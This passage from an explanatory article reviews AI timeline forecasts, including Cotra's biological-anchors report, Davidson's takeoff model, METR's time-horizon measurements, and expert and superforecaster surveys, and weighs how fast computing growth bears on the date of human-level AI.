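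One reply is that the calculation was only meant as a rough upper bound. Epoch AI's summary describes training a single huge model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. Those who give this reply concede much of Yudkowsky's point, because an upper bound of 2050 is compatible with transformative AI arriving in 2025. The bound also depends on the assumption that brute force works at the scale the anchors suggest.

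Another reply, a long comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's post presenting the report, defends the framework rather than the numbers. It compares the report to a climate model and argues that people who disagree should change its inputs. For example, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computing power can enter a higher training requirement. This helps two people find where they disagree, but the date then depends on the inputs each person chooses, and the comparison with the brain no longer constrains it much.

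Alexander replies that no new paradigm has appeared and that AI kept improving through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra's method assumed. But he says Yudkowsky was right to expect a date before 2050. He also found that using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the model's result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

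The evidence so far supports Cotra's account of how AI has improved, but it does not show that her anchors are right, because nobody yet knows how much computation human-level AI needs. Fast growth has also made the anchors less important to the forecast, which now depends mainly on how long that growth lasts. A thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by about seven and a half years if effective computation grows 2.5-fold a year, but by only three years if it grows 10.7-fold.

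### Hardware in the forecasts of 2026

Cotra's successors kept her measure of effective computation but added a feedback loop. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), AI speeds up its own development by automating research. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all human thinking tasks would take 10,000 times more effective computation than AI able to do 20% of them. His model's median time between the two was three years. Effective computation would have to grow about 21-fold a year, twice the recent rate, so the forecast depends on AI speeding up progress.

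Newer forecasts start from what AI systems can do instead of from the brain. The research organisation METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

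These numbers can give a date the same way Moravec's did. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. Three weeks of work is about 120 hours and three months about 500, or 2.9 and 5 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, counting from METR's test in March 2026, AI would reach those levels between spring and late 2027. Ten doublings now take 40 months instead of Moravec's 15 years, so a wrong guess about the threshold shifts the date much less. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Alexander warns that a horizon on METR's test tasks does not translate exactly into real work.

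These forecasts treat hardware as a cause of the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total research computing with the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025, and finds that both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. The paper's model assumes that growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in computing, so if computing doubled half as often, the horizon would double every eight months instead of every four. The close match does not show how much of the horizon's growth was caused by computing, and the fitted line for chess ratings and computer speed has the same limitation.

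### How near is human-level AI?

Alexander writes that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. On this view, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Moravec's of 2030 look reasonable, while Cotra's of 2050 looks late. Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. The case for early dates is that AI has improved at a measurable rate for years and few doublings seem to remain.

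Other forecasters still expect a long wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming human-level AI arrives this century. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much stricter standard than a long time horizon on programming tasks. Limits on electrical power and the length of training runs may also slow the growth of computing.

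The 2026 evidence favours earlier dates than Cotra's 2050, because effective computation has grown much faster than she assumed. It does not show how much earlier, since the thresholds in the newer forecasts are guesses too. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard, graded the main predictions of an essay that had forecast human-level AI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and the other four were open or too early to grade.

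If a machine reaches human level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong about the cost of the hardware. He expected a computer that could match a human brain to cost well under $1,000 by then. On current trends, $1,000 will buy about a hundredth of the computing power he thought a brain needed, and the machine will probably have been trained in a data centre that cost billions of dollars.
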